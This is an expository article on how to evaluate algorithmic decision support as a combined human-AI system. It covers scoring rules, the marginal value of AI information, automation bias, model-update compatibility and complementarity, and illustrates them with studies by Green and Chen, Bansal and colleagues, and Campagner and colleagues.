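# How to judge and design algorithmic decision support: standards for the human-AI system as a whole

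## Decision support and what is needed to judge it

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a person predictions, recommendations or other information but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use it in diagnosis, judges in setting bail, and public agencies in child welfare cases. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, traces the ambition behind it to the 1960s, when enthusiasts for operations research hoped that mathematics would make organisations' decisions scientific and perhaps replace the people who made them. Practitioners lost interest in the 1980s, but large data sets later revived the hope. The yearly number of publications on decision support doubled between 2014 and 2021, to almost 49,000, but use has not kept pace. A review of clinical systems by Kouri and colleagues (2022), which Meyer cites, found that practitioners used the support, on average, on only 34.2% of the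 occasions when they could have.

A decision support tool does not have to recommend anything. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) defines one as any system that supports the process of deciding, and the definition depends on who makes the final decision. Software that only helps a doctor weigh one treatment against another would count.

### Support, automation and the cases between

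Under full automation, no person makes the individual decision. One example is IDx-DR, a device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018 to screen people with diabetes for damage to the retina. It analyses images of the eye. A positive result sends the patient to an eye care professional, and a negative result comes with an instruction to screen again in 12 months. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, it was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. If a doctor saw the same image and result and chose whether to refer the patient, the device would be decision support.

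Kentucky's courts use one risk score both to support judges' decisions and to release some defendants without a judge. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes how staff score each arrested person on the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again while on release. In many cases a judge receives the score with the charges and the criminal record, and decides. But if the score is low or moderate and the charge is a non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanour, court rules let staff release the defendant without calling a judge. A specialist checks that the case qualifies, but nobody weighs it afresh, so this second track is much closer to automation than to decision support.

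A system can also move from supporting decisions to making them while it is in service. In January 2026, Utah began letting a chatbot named Doctronic renew prescriptions. Doctors reviewed every order at first, but the company expected to move soon to refills without that review, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A 2016 US statute exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives current guidance on it. One of the conditions, quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation. Because this condition concerns the software's purpose, a product could meet it and still make the decisions in practice, if a doctor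 accepts every recommendation without reading it.

The *human-AI system*, made up of the person, the AI and the protocol by which they interact, produces the decisions. The software alone therefore doesn't determine the kind of arrangement or the quality of the decisions. The *protocol* is the set of rules for the interaction, such as who judges first, what the AI shows and when, and who may overrule whom. A common protocol in experiments is the Judge-Advisor System, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses in a typical form. The participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction and states how confident they are. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation and make a final prediction. Comparing the participant's two predictions shows how far the advice moved them.

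*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter version for professional use. The screen hides the AI's output until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. The paper leaves open whether this helps, since recording an estimate first might protect the accountant from bad advice or might entrench a wrong first impression. Because the model would be the same in either case, finding out which happens requires observing the accountant, the model and the screen together.

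*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea in a formula. It treats the assisted person as a single decision rule, δ(H, A), which turns what the human knows (H) and what the AI signals (A) into a decision. One of its examples shows that a good doctor and a good model can perform poorly together if the doctor doesn't realise that the model has already taken the patient's key test results into account. The doctor then adds the same results to the model's recommendation a second time and becomes far too confident.

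### The parts of a decision problem

We can judge a decision as good or bad only if we know the decision-maker's options and what was at stake. To specify these, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses a definition of a *decision problem* from statistics and economics. A decision problem has four parts, which the paper illustrates with a traveller choosing whether to book a flight that may be delayed.

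- The **state** is the fact that is uncertain at the time of the decision: the flight will be delayed or it will not.
- The **signal** is the information the traveller gets about the state, here the airline, the route, the time of day and an AI's prediction.
- The **action** is what the traveller can do: book or not book.
- The **scoring rule** gives each action a score in each state.

Hullman and colleagues use these scores, which one can read as dollars:

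| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Do not book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

The last part of the decision problem is how often each signal occurs together with each state. The traveller needs this to turn a prediction into a probability. Let *q* be the probability of a delay given the signal the traveller has seen. Booking then has an expected score of 0.5(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 0.5 − 1.5*q*. Not booking has an expected score of −0.5(1 − *q*) + 0.8*q*, or −0.5 + 1.3*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.36, so the traveller should book below that figure and not book above it. If the probability of a delay is 40%, the traveller should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time.

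To illustrate the value of a signal, suppose that 20 of every 100 flights are delayed. A traveller with no other information should always book, for an average score of 0.20. An AI then flags 30 of the 100 flights, and 15 of those turn out late, as do 5 of the other 70. A traveller who books only the unflagged flights averages 0.32. The AI is right about 80 flights in 100. A program that predicts "on time" for every flight is equally accurate but doesn't improve the traveller's score.

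Much of the evidence on assisted decisions depends on this definition. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which participants choose whether to book 20 flights with the help of a model that is 80% accurate, and lose 50 cents for each mistake. Participants who also see explanations of the model's predictions follow its wrong advice more often, and the experimenters conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. That conclusion does not follow, because even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the best choice. Participants are not told how often flights are delayed, and they cannot get the missing probability from the confidence figure on their screens. Hullman and colleagues also checked 46 real studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants enough information, in at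 least one condition, to support such a claim.

A scoring rule defines success in one problem. It is an example of a *normative criterion*, a standard for good judgments or decisions against which real ones can be measured. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, insists that such a standard needs a justification independent of what people actually do. If we derive the standard from people's behaviour by assuming that they are rational, we will simply conclude that they are rational and need no help.

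Baron separates *normative* models, which are standards for judging decisions, from *prescriptive* models, which are designs for improving them, and *descriptive* models, which explain how people decide. The first two need to be kept apart because a standard that works for grading decisions can be impractical for making them. A researcher can spend a week computing the best possible choice for each flight and then grade travellers by it. A traveller who did the same computation before every booking would lose more time than the better choices were worth, and might do best with a rough rule such as "avoid flagged flights". The standard is then expected score, and the design is the rough rule, which is judged by the expected score it achieves. Baron also warns against designing a remedy before showing that a problem exists. His example is the many programmes that taught divergent thinking on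 the assumption that a lack of it held back creativity, when the evidence indicated that this was not a common problem.

### One thousand referrals

Suppose that a clinic faces 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about whether to refer a patient to a specialist, and that the right answer to each one later becomes known. (The numbers are invented.) The clinic has a record of what the doctor would have decided alone and of what the AI would have decided alone:

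| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 540 | 140 | 680 |
| Doctor wrong | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The doctor alone gets 680 decisions right, and the AI alone gets 800. When the doctor sees the AI's recommendation before making the final decision, 770 are right. Is this a good system?

The doctor and AI together make the right decision for 90 more patients than the doctor alone. If the law requires that a doctor decide, this may be the only comparison that matters to the clinic. But together they make 30 more wrong decisions than the AI alone, even though the clinic also pays for the doctor's time. The system therefore lacks complementarity, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A stricter evaluation would compare the system's score of 770 with the rational benchmark, the best expected score obtainable from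 the information available at the time. The table does not include that benchmark.

All these comparisons use a scoring rule that counts every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that an unnecessary referral does one unit of harm and a missed referral does five. If 100 of the AI's 200 errors are missed referrals, and only 50 of the assisted doctor's 230 are, the AI's errors do 600 units of harm and the assisted doctor's do 430. Weighting the same errors by harm therefore ranks the assisted doctor above the AI, even though the assisted doctor made 30 more errors.

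The total of 770 right decisions also does not show how the doctor reached it. The doctor and the AI agree in 600 cases and disagree in 400. If the doctor keeps every shared answer, 540 of those are right, so the other 230 right decisions must come from the disagreements. The doctor could get those 230 by switching to the AI's answer in only 90 disagreements, correctly each time, or by switching in 370, including all 140 in which the AI was wrong.

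Those two doctors have opposite faults, which psychologists call *automation bias* and *algorithm aversion*. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion and disregard evidence against it, even when that evidence is correct. It leads people to act on false alarms and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept similar advice from a person (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015, cited by Meyer). It is far from universal, since Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found cases in which people preferred an algorithm's judgment.

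Both doctors get the same mark when the clinic judges the system after the fact, which requires only the outcomes and a standard. But the difference between them is crucial when the clinic redesigns the system, because it then needs some account of why the 230 errors happened. The first doctor might need evidence of how good the AI is, while the second might need to record an opinion before seeing the recommendation, or a clearer view of where the AI tends to fail. Knowing afterwards who was right in each case isn't enough for a redesign. The instruction "follow the AI in the 260 cases where only it is right, and yourself in the 140 where only you are" would produce 940 right decisions if doctors could obey it, but they can't, because nobody knows at the time of the decision which case is which.

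Green and colleagues made an early attempt to say what an assisted decision should achieve. Their three principles, which appear in the survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), are that people should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it; that they should judge its performance and their own correctly and adjust their use of it accordingly; and that they should use it without bias regarding race, gender and other sensitive attributes. The clinic meets the first principle, but we cannot tell from the number of right answers whether it meets the other two. Current standards are broader. They cover complementarity; appropriate reliance and the best use of the available information; the effect of support on decisions in real use; justified acceptance of advice together with the person's own reasoning; and the fairness, legitimacy and responsibility of the whole arrangement.

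## Judging the model or judging the human-AI system

A developer can describe a decision support tool by its accuracy on past cases or by its *calibration*. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, the events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Accuracy and calibration are *model-centred standards* because they apply only to the AI's outputs. A *system-centred standard* applies to the human-AI system's decisions or their effects. In the clinic with 1,000 referrals, the AI alone was right in 800 cases, and the doctor with the AI's help was right in 770. The first figure is a model-centred result and the second is a system-centred one, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether the clinic bought a good tool.

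Model-centred standards have large practical advantages. A developer can run a model on 10,000 old cases before any patient depends on it, repeat the test after every change, and compare the result with a rival model's on the same cases. Tests with people are much harder to repeat, because people get tired, remember cases and differ from one another. The developer also controls the model but not its users. If a hospital gives its staff no training and they misread the output, it seems unfair to call the model bad, and a second hospital with well-trained staff would learn little from the first one's results.

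A theoretical argument supports the same view. An informative signal can never lower an ideally rational user's expected score, because she will act on it only when doing so improves that score. This assumes that she shares the goals behind the scoring rule. A surgeon who wants to protect her success rate could use a better risk prediction to turn away the patients who most need an operation. Amin and colleagues analyze a case where a person and an AI each have a noisy estimate of the same quantity, and the person knows exactly how the two estimates are related. A more precise AI then always improves her decisions, as long as the share of its information that she already has stays the same. If real users were like this, a developer could focus on improving the model and expect better decisions.

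### What a signal adds to what the user knows

Even for a rational user, a model's own score can be a poor guide to how much the model will help. Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal, v(S), as the difference in expected loss between the best possible decision without the signal and the best possible decision with it. A loss is a score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. In the flight example, the AI's flags raised the average score of a traveller with no other information from $0.20 to $0.32, so the value of the AI's signal, v(A), is $0.12 per flight.

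Most users of decision support already know something, however. If H is what the user knows, the *marginal value of AI information* is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v(A, H) is the value of having both. Suppose that the traveller reads a weather forecast that warns of exactly the flights that the AI flags. The forecast is worth $0.12 per flight to her, and the forecast and the AI together are also worth $0.12, so the AI adds nothing. The same AI would still be worth $0.12 per flight to someone who had not seen the forecast.

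Conversely, two signals that are each worthless alone can be valuable together. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor should treat only patients whose probability of disease is above 50%. The doctor's examination and the AI's reading of a scan each come out positive or negative. For each, a positive result is 20 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (a *likelihood ratio* of 20), and the two results are independent among sick patients and among healthy ones. The odds of disease start at 1 to 99. One positive result multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%, so the doctor should not treat. A second positive result raises the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80%, so the doctor should treat.

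Neither result can change the decision alone, so v(A) and v(H) are both zero. To calculate their combined value, suppose each result is positive for 60% of sick patients and 3% of healthy ones. A threshold of 50% means failing to treat a sick patient is as bad as treating a healthy one. Among 100,000 patients, treating nobody produces 1,000 errors. Treating only the patients with two positive results reaches 360 sick people and about 89 healthy ones, which leaves 729 errors. The AI's signal therefore lets the doctor avoid 271 errors, even though the AI alone would avoid none. Amin and colleagues give a similar example with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. One positive result raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83.1%.

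They also prove that the ratio v(A | H) / v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. The traveller with the weather forecast has a ratio of zero. The medical example has no finite ratio because v(A) is zero, but it would have one if the AI could also identify with certainty a few of the sick patients it now misses. With 10 such patients, v(A) would be 10 errors per 100,000 patients, v(A | H) would be 281, and the ratio would be about 28. With 100 such patients, the ratio would be 3.7.

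The result shows that accuracy and usefulness can be unrelated, but not that they usually are. It means nobody can work out v(A | H) from v(A) without knowing what the user knows. A hospital choosing between two models might do better with the less accurate one if that model is good at the cases its doctors get wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

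### Users who respond imperfectly

The marginal value is the benefit to a user who makes the best possible use of both sources. For a family of common loss functions that includes squared error, Amin and colleagues show that the real benefit of assistance is v(A | H) minus a *behavioural penalty*, which measures how far the user's decisions are from the best ones. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the user decides worse with the AI than without it.

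In the disease example, suppose the AI's reading is only a copy of the doctor's examination, but the doctor mistakes it for independent evidence, an error called *correlation neglect*. The doctor will put the probability of disease at 80% when it is really 17%, and will treat 3,570 patients, of whom only 600 are sick. That produces 3,370 errors, compared with 1,000 if the doctor had treated nobody.

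*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), an early study of imperfect users, examines what happens when a developer updates a model. In its example, a doctor uses an AI to predict which patients will need to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The new version is better by the usual model-centred standard, but the doctor may accept its mistakes because she does not know that it is now less reliable on elderly patients.

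To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

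Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and these workers did better than workers who kept the old Marvin. For another group, Marvin started to fail on objects it had previously got right. These workers did worse than those who kept the old Marvin, although their AI was more accurate.

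The payments explain part of this result. A worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The gain over the remaining 75 objects is 15 cents, less than the cost of wrongly trusting Marvin once. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the effect would probably be weaker if the penalty for mistakes were smaller. Performance also stabilised again once workers had learned the new errors, so a longer game might have favoured the more accurate model.

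Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces harmful updates. They measured this with a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Predictive performance rose every time, but the compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training improved compatibility, with little loss of performance at first and more as compatibility rose further. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the penalty to individual users, and the gains varied widely between them. Developers should check where the errors have moved before releasing an update, and tell users.

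People can also misuse a model that never changes. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) proposed three principles for assisted decisions and tested whether people meet them. The principles are accuracy, reliability (judging the model and oneself correctly) and fairness. They built one model from the records of 47,141 US defendants to predict who would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and another from 206,913 loans to predict who would fail to repay. In March 2019, 1,156 online participants judged defendants and 732 judged loans. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the probability of a bad outcome in steps of 10 percentage points.

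Participants saw the profiles in one of six conditions. One group had no help from the model. The other five saw its prediction, either on its own or with one change: it was already filled in as their answer, they had to make their own prediction first, they got an explanation, or they learned the true outcome after each case. Green and Chen scored each answer as 1 minus the squared difference between the answer and the outcome. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer of 50% always scores 0.75. The table gives average scores, with the last row calculated from the outcome rates in the two samples.

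| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants shown the model's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model's prediction, then the true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The model improved people's predictions in almost every condition, so the principle of accuracy was largely met. But people's accuracy was low to begin with. The last row shows that even participants who saw the plain prediction did slightly worse than someone who gave the same answer for everybody.

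Testing the model alone could not have shown how much results would differ between the conditions. Showing people the true outcomes made their predictions worse. After the first case, many of them stopped following the model and moved their answers towards 0% and 100%, apparently because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no. When people made their own predictions before seeing the model's, even those first answers were unexpectedly better than the answers of people who never saw the model, which suggests that they had learned something from the earlier cases.

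Participants did not meet the principle of reliability in any condition. They saw the model in ten combinations of condition and case type. They relied on it more when its predictions were better in only one of these combinations, and relied on it less when its predictions were better in three. Greater confidence did not go with better performance in any condition.

The study's fairness results are its strongest evidence for looking beyond the model. The model did not use race and was well calibrated. Yet when it estimated a defendant's risk as higher than people did without help, participants who saw the plain prediction moved 50% of the way towards it for black defendants and only 12% for white defendants. Making people predict first reduced this gap from 38 percentage points to 7.

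Green and Chen calculate that the difference between the best and worst conditions was equivalent to a change in the model's performance of 3.4% for defendants and 4.3% for loans. This conversion is rough because it compares cases on which the same model did well or badly, and some of those cases may have been easier to predict. The participants were also laypeople rather than judges or loan officers. The model alone predicted more accurately than the assisted participants in every condition, and predictions tended to be better in conditions where people followed it more often. The study is evidence that the protocol affects accuracy, but it also suggests that the quality of the model matters a great deal.

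Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

### Trade-offs in the model and trade-offs between values

Model-centred standards also influence debates about values, especially about whether to trade accuracy for fairness or interpretability. Interpretability is roughly how well people can understand how a model works. A developer who considers only models that satisfy a fairness rule, or only models that are easy to understand, has fewer models to choose from. The best of these can't be more accurate than the best model overall, and may be less accurate. Many people conclude that making a model fair or easy to understand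 means giving up accuracy, and that society must decide which it values more.

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) rejects this inference because a less accurate model does not always produce less accurate decisions. An earlier version of the paper gives an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The figures are average losses, so lower is better.

| | First kind of patient | Second kind of patient | Overall |
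|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Model 1 is more accurate than Model 2. But if each kind of patient goes to either the doctor or the model, whichever is better with that kind, the average loss is 0.475 for the doctor with Model 1 and 0.45 for the doctor with Model 2. The less accurate model improves the combined result more because it does well with the kinds of patients the doctor does poorly with.

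The example assumes that someone knows these strengths and assigns each patient accordingly. A hospital can do that if the two kinds of patient are easy to tell apart and it has measured performance on each. If doctors must judge for themselves when the model is reliable, the advantage may disappear, since Green and Chen's participants could not do this. The most accurate model may still be the wrong choice, but a hospital needs evidence about its own doctors to know whether it is.

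Fazelpour applies the same reasoning to interpretability. The philosopher London argued in 2019 that accurate and reliable decisions matter more in medicine than understanding how a model works. One can agree with him and still choose a simpler, less accurate model, if doctors combine its output better with their own knowledge and so make more accurate decisions. Whether they do has to be tested. In Green and Chen's experiment, predictions were no better with explanations than with the number alone. Fazelpour replies to such findings that the failure of one technique does not show that understanding is worthless. That is fair, but anyone who accepts a less accurate model to get better decisions still needs a technique that produces them.

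Model properties can also fail to match the values we care about in other ways. A model may predict the wrong thing, such as spending on healthcare instead of the need for it. Spending is a poor measure of need, especially for Black patients, and a better measure could improve both fairness and the kind of accuracy that doctors care about. Sacrificing accuracy may also fail to improve fairness. If a fairness rule leads a bank to lend to people who cannot repay, the defaults damage their credit records and can widen the gap that the rule was supposed to close.

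Fazelpour allows that values can still conflict. For example, letting more people take part in a system's design can improve decisions but also delay them. The design rule is to compare the decisions each option would lead to before accepting a worse model for the sake of some other value.

### What model tests are still for

Someone who prefers model-centred standards can accept all this and still argue that system tests are too local, expensive and short-lived to serve as standards.

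Green and Chen's results partly support the claim that findings from one setting may not hold in another. Explanations led people to rely on the model more when it was right about loans, but had the opposite effect for defendants. However, the five ways of presenting the model ranked similarly for both kinds of case, so some lessons about how to present a model may carry over. Both groups were online participants, so this is weak evidence about judges or bank staff.

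A more serious problem is that testing the human-AI system takes a lot of people's time. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a new display raises its doctors' accuracy from 75% to 77%. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the clinic needs more than 7,000 decisions with each display, and probably more if the same doctors make many of them. A developer can run a model on that many old cases without taking up any doctor's time.

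Bansal and colleagues' experiment also supports the critics, because it shows that an update can change how well people and an AI work together. A careful study of doctors using one version may therefore be a poor guide to how they would perform with the next. A regulator that demanded a full user study for every update would either slow improvements or rely on results for software that nobody uses any more.

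These are good reasons to run fewer system tests and to choose them carefully, but they don't make a model's accuracy a reliable measure of the decisions people will make with it. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) suggests three sensible tiers of testing. Cheap tests of the model alone screen for basic capability. Substitutes for tests with people help developers improve the design quickly. Full tests with real participants are for systems close to deployment, or for establishing how well people and AI perform together in a new field. Some systems also need thorough testing on their own, such as self-driving cars, even though these will share the road with human drivers.

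Screening can reject an informative model if it uses the wrong measure. The AI that raised the probability of disease from 1% to 17% on its own never changed a decision, so it would fail a test that counted correct decisions. A test of how much its results shift the probabilities would show that it was informative. Model tests can also borrow from research on human-AI systems. The compatibility score came from thinking about users, but a developer can calculate it without users, from two models and a set of old cases.

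A clinic can also estimate v(A | H) from the model's outputs and a record of what its doctors decided without help. Since the behavioural penalty can only reduce the benefit, v(A | H) is an upper limit on what assistance can achieve. If the estimate is close to zero, that is a good reason not to pay for a user study. If it is high, the clinic needs a study, because neither the outputs nor the record can show how doctors will respond to the advice. The estimate will be rough, since a recorded decision leaves out much of what the doctor knew.

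Developers have some control over how people use their systems. They usually design the screen, and often decide whether people see the prediction before or after making their own. These choices changed both the accuracy and the fairness of the decisions in Green and Chen's experiment, so it is reasonable to hold developers responsible for testing them. The hospital or court that uses the system decides on training and staffing.

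### How far evaluation practice has moved

Researchers now test people and AI together fairly often, but seldom in real use. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an evaluation card, a short form for describing tests of human-AI systems. Researchers record what they evaluated, how, with whom, over how long, and how they checked that the evaluation was sound. Under "how", they distinguish *intrinsic* tests of a system's internal capabilities from *extrinsic* tests of how it performs in use.

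Ma and colleagues applied the card to 39 papers from 2022 to 2024 that introduced systems based on large language models. Of the 21 papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, 20 included an extrinsic test, compared with 10 of the 18 from conferences on language processing. Only two of the 39 deployed a system in the real world and studied how people behaved with it, one for three days and the other for more than six months. Only five had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 papers with numerical results from extrinsic tests, eight reported only users' own ratings, which can be high even if their decisions are no better.

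The sample covers systems with a user interface from two research communities, and many were not decision support, so these figures are only a rough guide to practice in hospitals or courts. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may fill in the card as a formality. As recently as August 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* criticized the field for often treating the performance of the AI alone as the only question worth asking.

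Some newer studies report all the figures that a system-centred comparison needs. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals (brief disturbances of sleep) in patients' sleep recordings. The study gives separate F1 scores for each person alone, the AI alone, and each person with the AI. F1 combines the share of real arousals found with the share of marks that are correct. People working with the AI averaged 0.56, and both they and the AI alone scored significantly higher than people working alone. But one person scored only about 0.43 with the AI's help, close to what people scored without it.

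## Complementarity: doing better than the person or the AI alone

An evaluator who has separate scores for the person, the AI and the two together can check whether combining them was worthwhile. A demanding standard is that the combination should do better than either one alone. If it doesn't, the person or the AI working alone would make decisions that are at least as good.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define this formally. Let L_H be the person's loss on a set of cases, L_AI the AI's loss on the same cases, and L_HAI their loss when they work together. The system achieves *complementarity* on those cases if

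L_HAI < min(L_H, L_AI).

*Augmentation* is weaker than complementarity because it requires only that L_HAI is below L_H. If every error counts as one unit of loss, the clinic's doctor has a loss of 320 alone and 230 with the AI's help, which is augmentation. There is no complementarity, because the AI alone has a lower loss of 200.

A different loss function can reverse this result. If missed referrals count five times as much as other errors, as before, the assisted doctor does less harm than the AI. The system would then be complementary if the assisted doctor also did less harm than the unaided doctor. The assisted doctor does 430 units of harm, and the unaided doctor's 320 errors would do more than that if at least 28 of them were missed referrals.

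The right standard also depends on the clinic's alternatives. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) observe in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems usually assume complementarity, because otherwise they would just use the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a suitable measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

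### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

The human-AI system beats the AI alone only if the person turns more of the AI's wrong answers into right final decisions than right answers into wrong ones. The system's number of right decisions equals the AI's number of right answers, plus the errors the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils.

Suppose the clinic's doctor corrected 35 of the AI's 200 errors but changed 65 of its 800 right answers to wrong ones. That leaves 800 + 35 − 65, or 770, right answers. To beat the AI despite those 65 wrong changes, the doctor would have had to correct at least 66 errors.

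The same condition can use rates. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The system beats the AI if (1 − *a*)*c* > *as*, which means

*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

If the AI is 80% accurate, the correction rate must be more than 4 times the spoiling rate. At 90% it must be more than 9 times, and at 99% more than 99 times. The doctor's correction rate is 17.5% and the spoiling rate is 8.1%, a ratio of about 2.2.

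Even that ratio overstates how well the doctor chose when to override the AI. The doctor kept their own answer in 35 of the 140 cases where only they were right, and in 65 of the 260 where only the AI was right, which is 25% of each. A program that kept the doctor's answer in a random quarter of the disagreements would also average 770 correct answers. The doctor seems selective only because the doctor and the AI disagree more often when the AI is wrong.

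In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a similar condition for outperforming both the person and the AI. They assume that whenever the two agree, the final decision is their shared answer. Complementarity then requires that the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overriding its right answers, and that the AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. In the clinic, the doctor switched correctly in 195 cases and wrongly in 105, so the advice helped the doctor, but the doctor did not improve on the AI's answers. If the AI is more accurate than the person, a clinic only needs to check the requirement on the person, because a system that beats the AI must also beat the person.

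Campagner and his co-authors also give a general condition that allows the final decision to differ from an answer the person and the AI share. This can matter, as in the earlier disease example, where each alone would have treated nobody, but together they corrected 360 errors and made only 89 right answers wrong.

The same paper applies these conditions to seven clinical data sets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final one. The last two columns of the table below combine the paper's counts.

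| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
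| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |

Only the last three systems were complementary, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate on their own than the AI. The MRI results show how hard the condition is to meet. Radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors and changed only 20% of its right answers to wrong ones, but that ratio of 3.3 was below the 4.1 they needed.

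Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that clinicians in the four studies without complementarity did worse than the AI mainly because they ignored its good advice. These clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 16% to 41% of the time. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the X-ray study had only 12 images, so its large gain may not be typical.

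### When different strengths are enough

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines how much a person's and an algorithm's strengths must differ for the pair to do better than either alone. In one example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.50. Two kinds of patient are equally common, and the doctor gives their own judgment a weight of 25% for the first kind and 75% for the second. The table shows average losses for two possible pairs of doctor and algorithm.

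| | Doctor | Algorithm | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths: first kind of patient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Similar strengths: second kind | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Similar strengths: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Different strengths: first kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Different strengths: second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Different strengths: average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

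The averages for the doctor and the algorithm are the same in both pairs, and so are the weights. Only the pair with more different strengths is complementary. Donahue and her co-authors show that, when the algorithm is better on average, complementarity requires

(H − A) · E[*w*] < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*).

Here H and A are the average losses of the doctor and the algorithm, *h* and *a* are their losses on a given kind of patient, and *w* is the weight on the doctor's judgment. The left side is the average loss added by giving weight to the weaker party, which is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both pairs. The right side is a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. It is high if the doctor has more influence on the kinds of patient where the algorithm does relatively badly. It is 0.10 for the first pair, which is too low, and 0.175 for the second, which is high enough.

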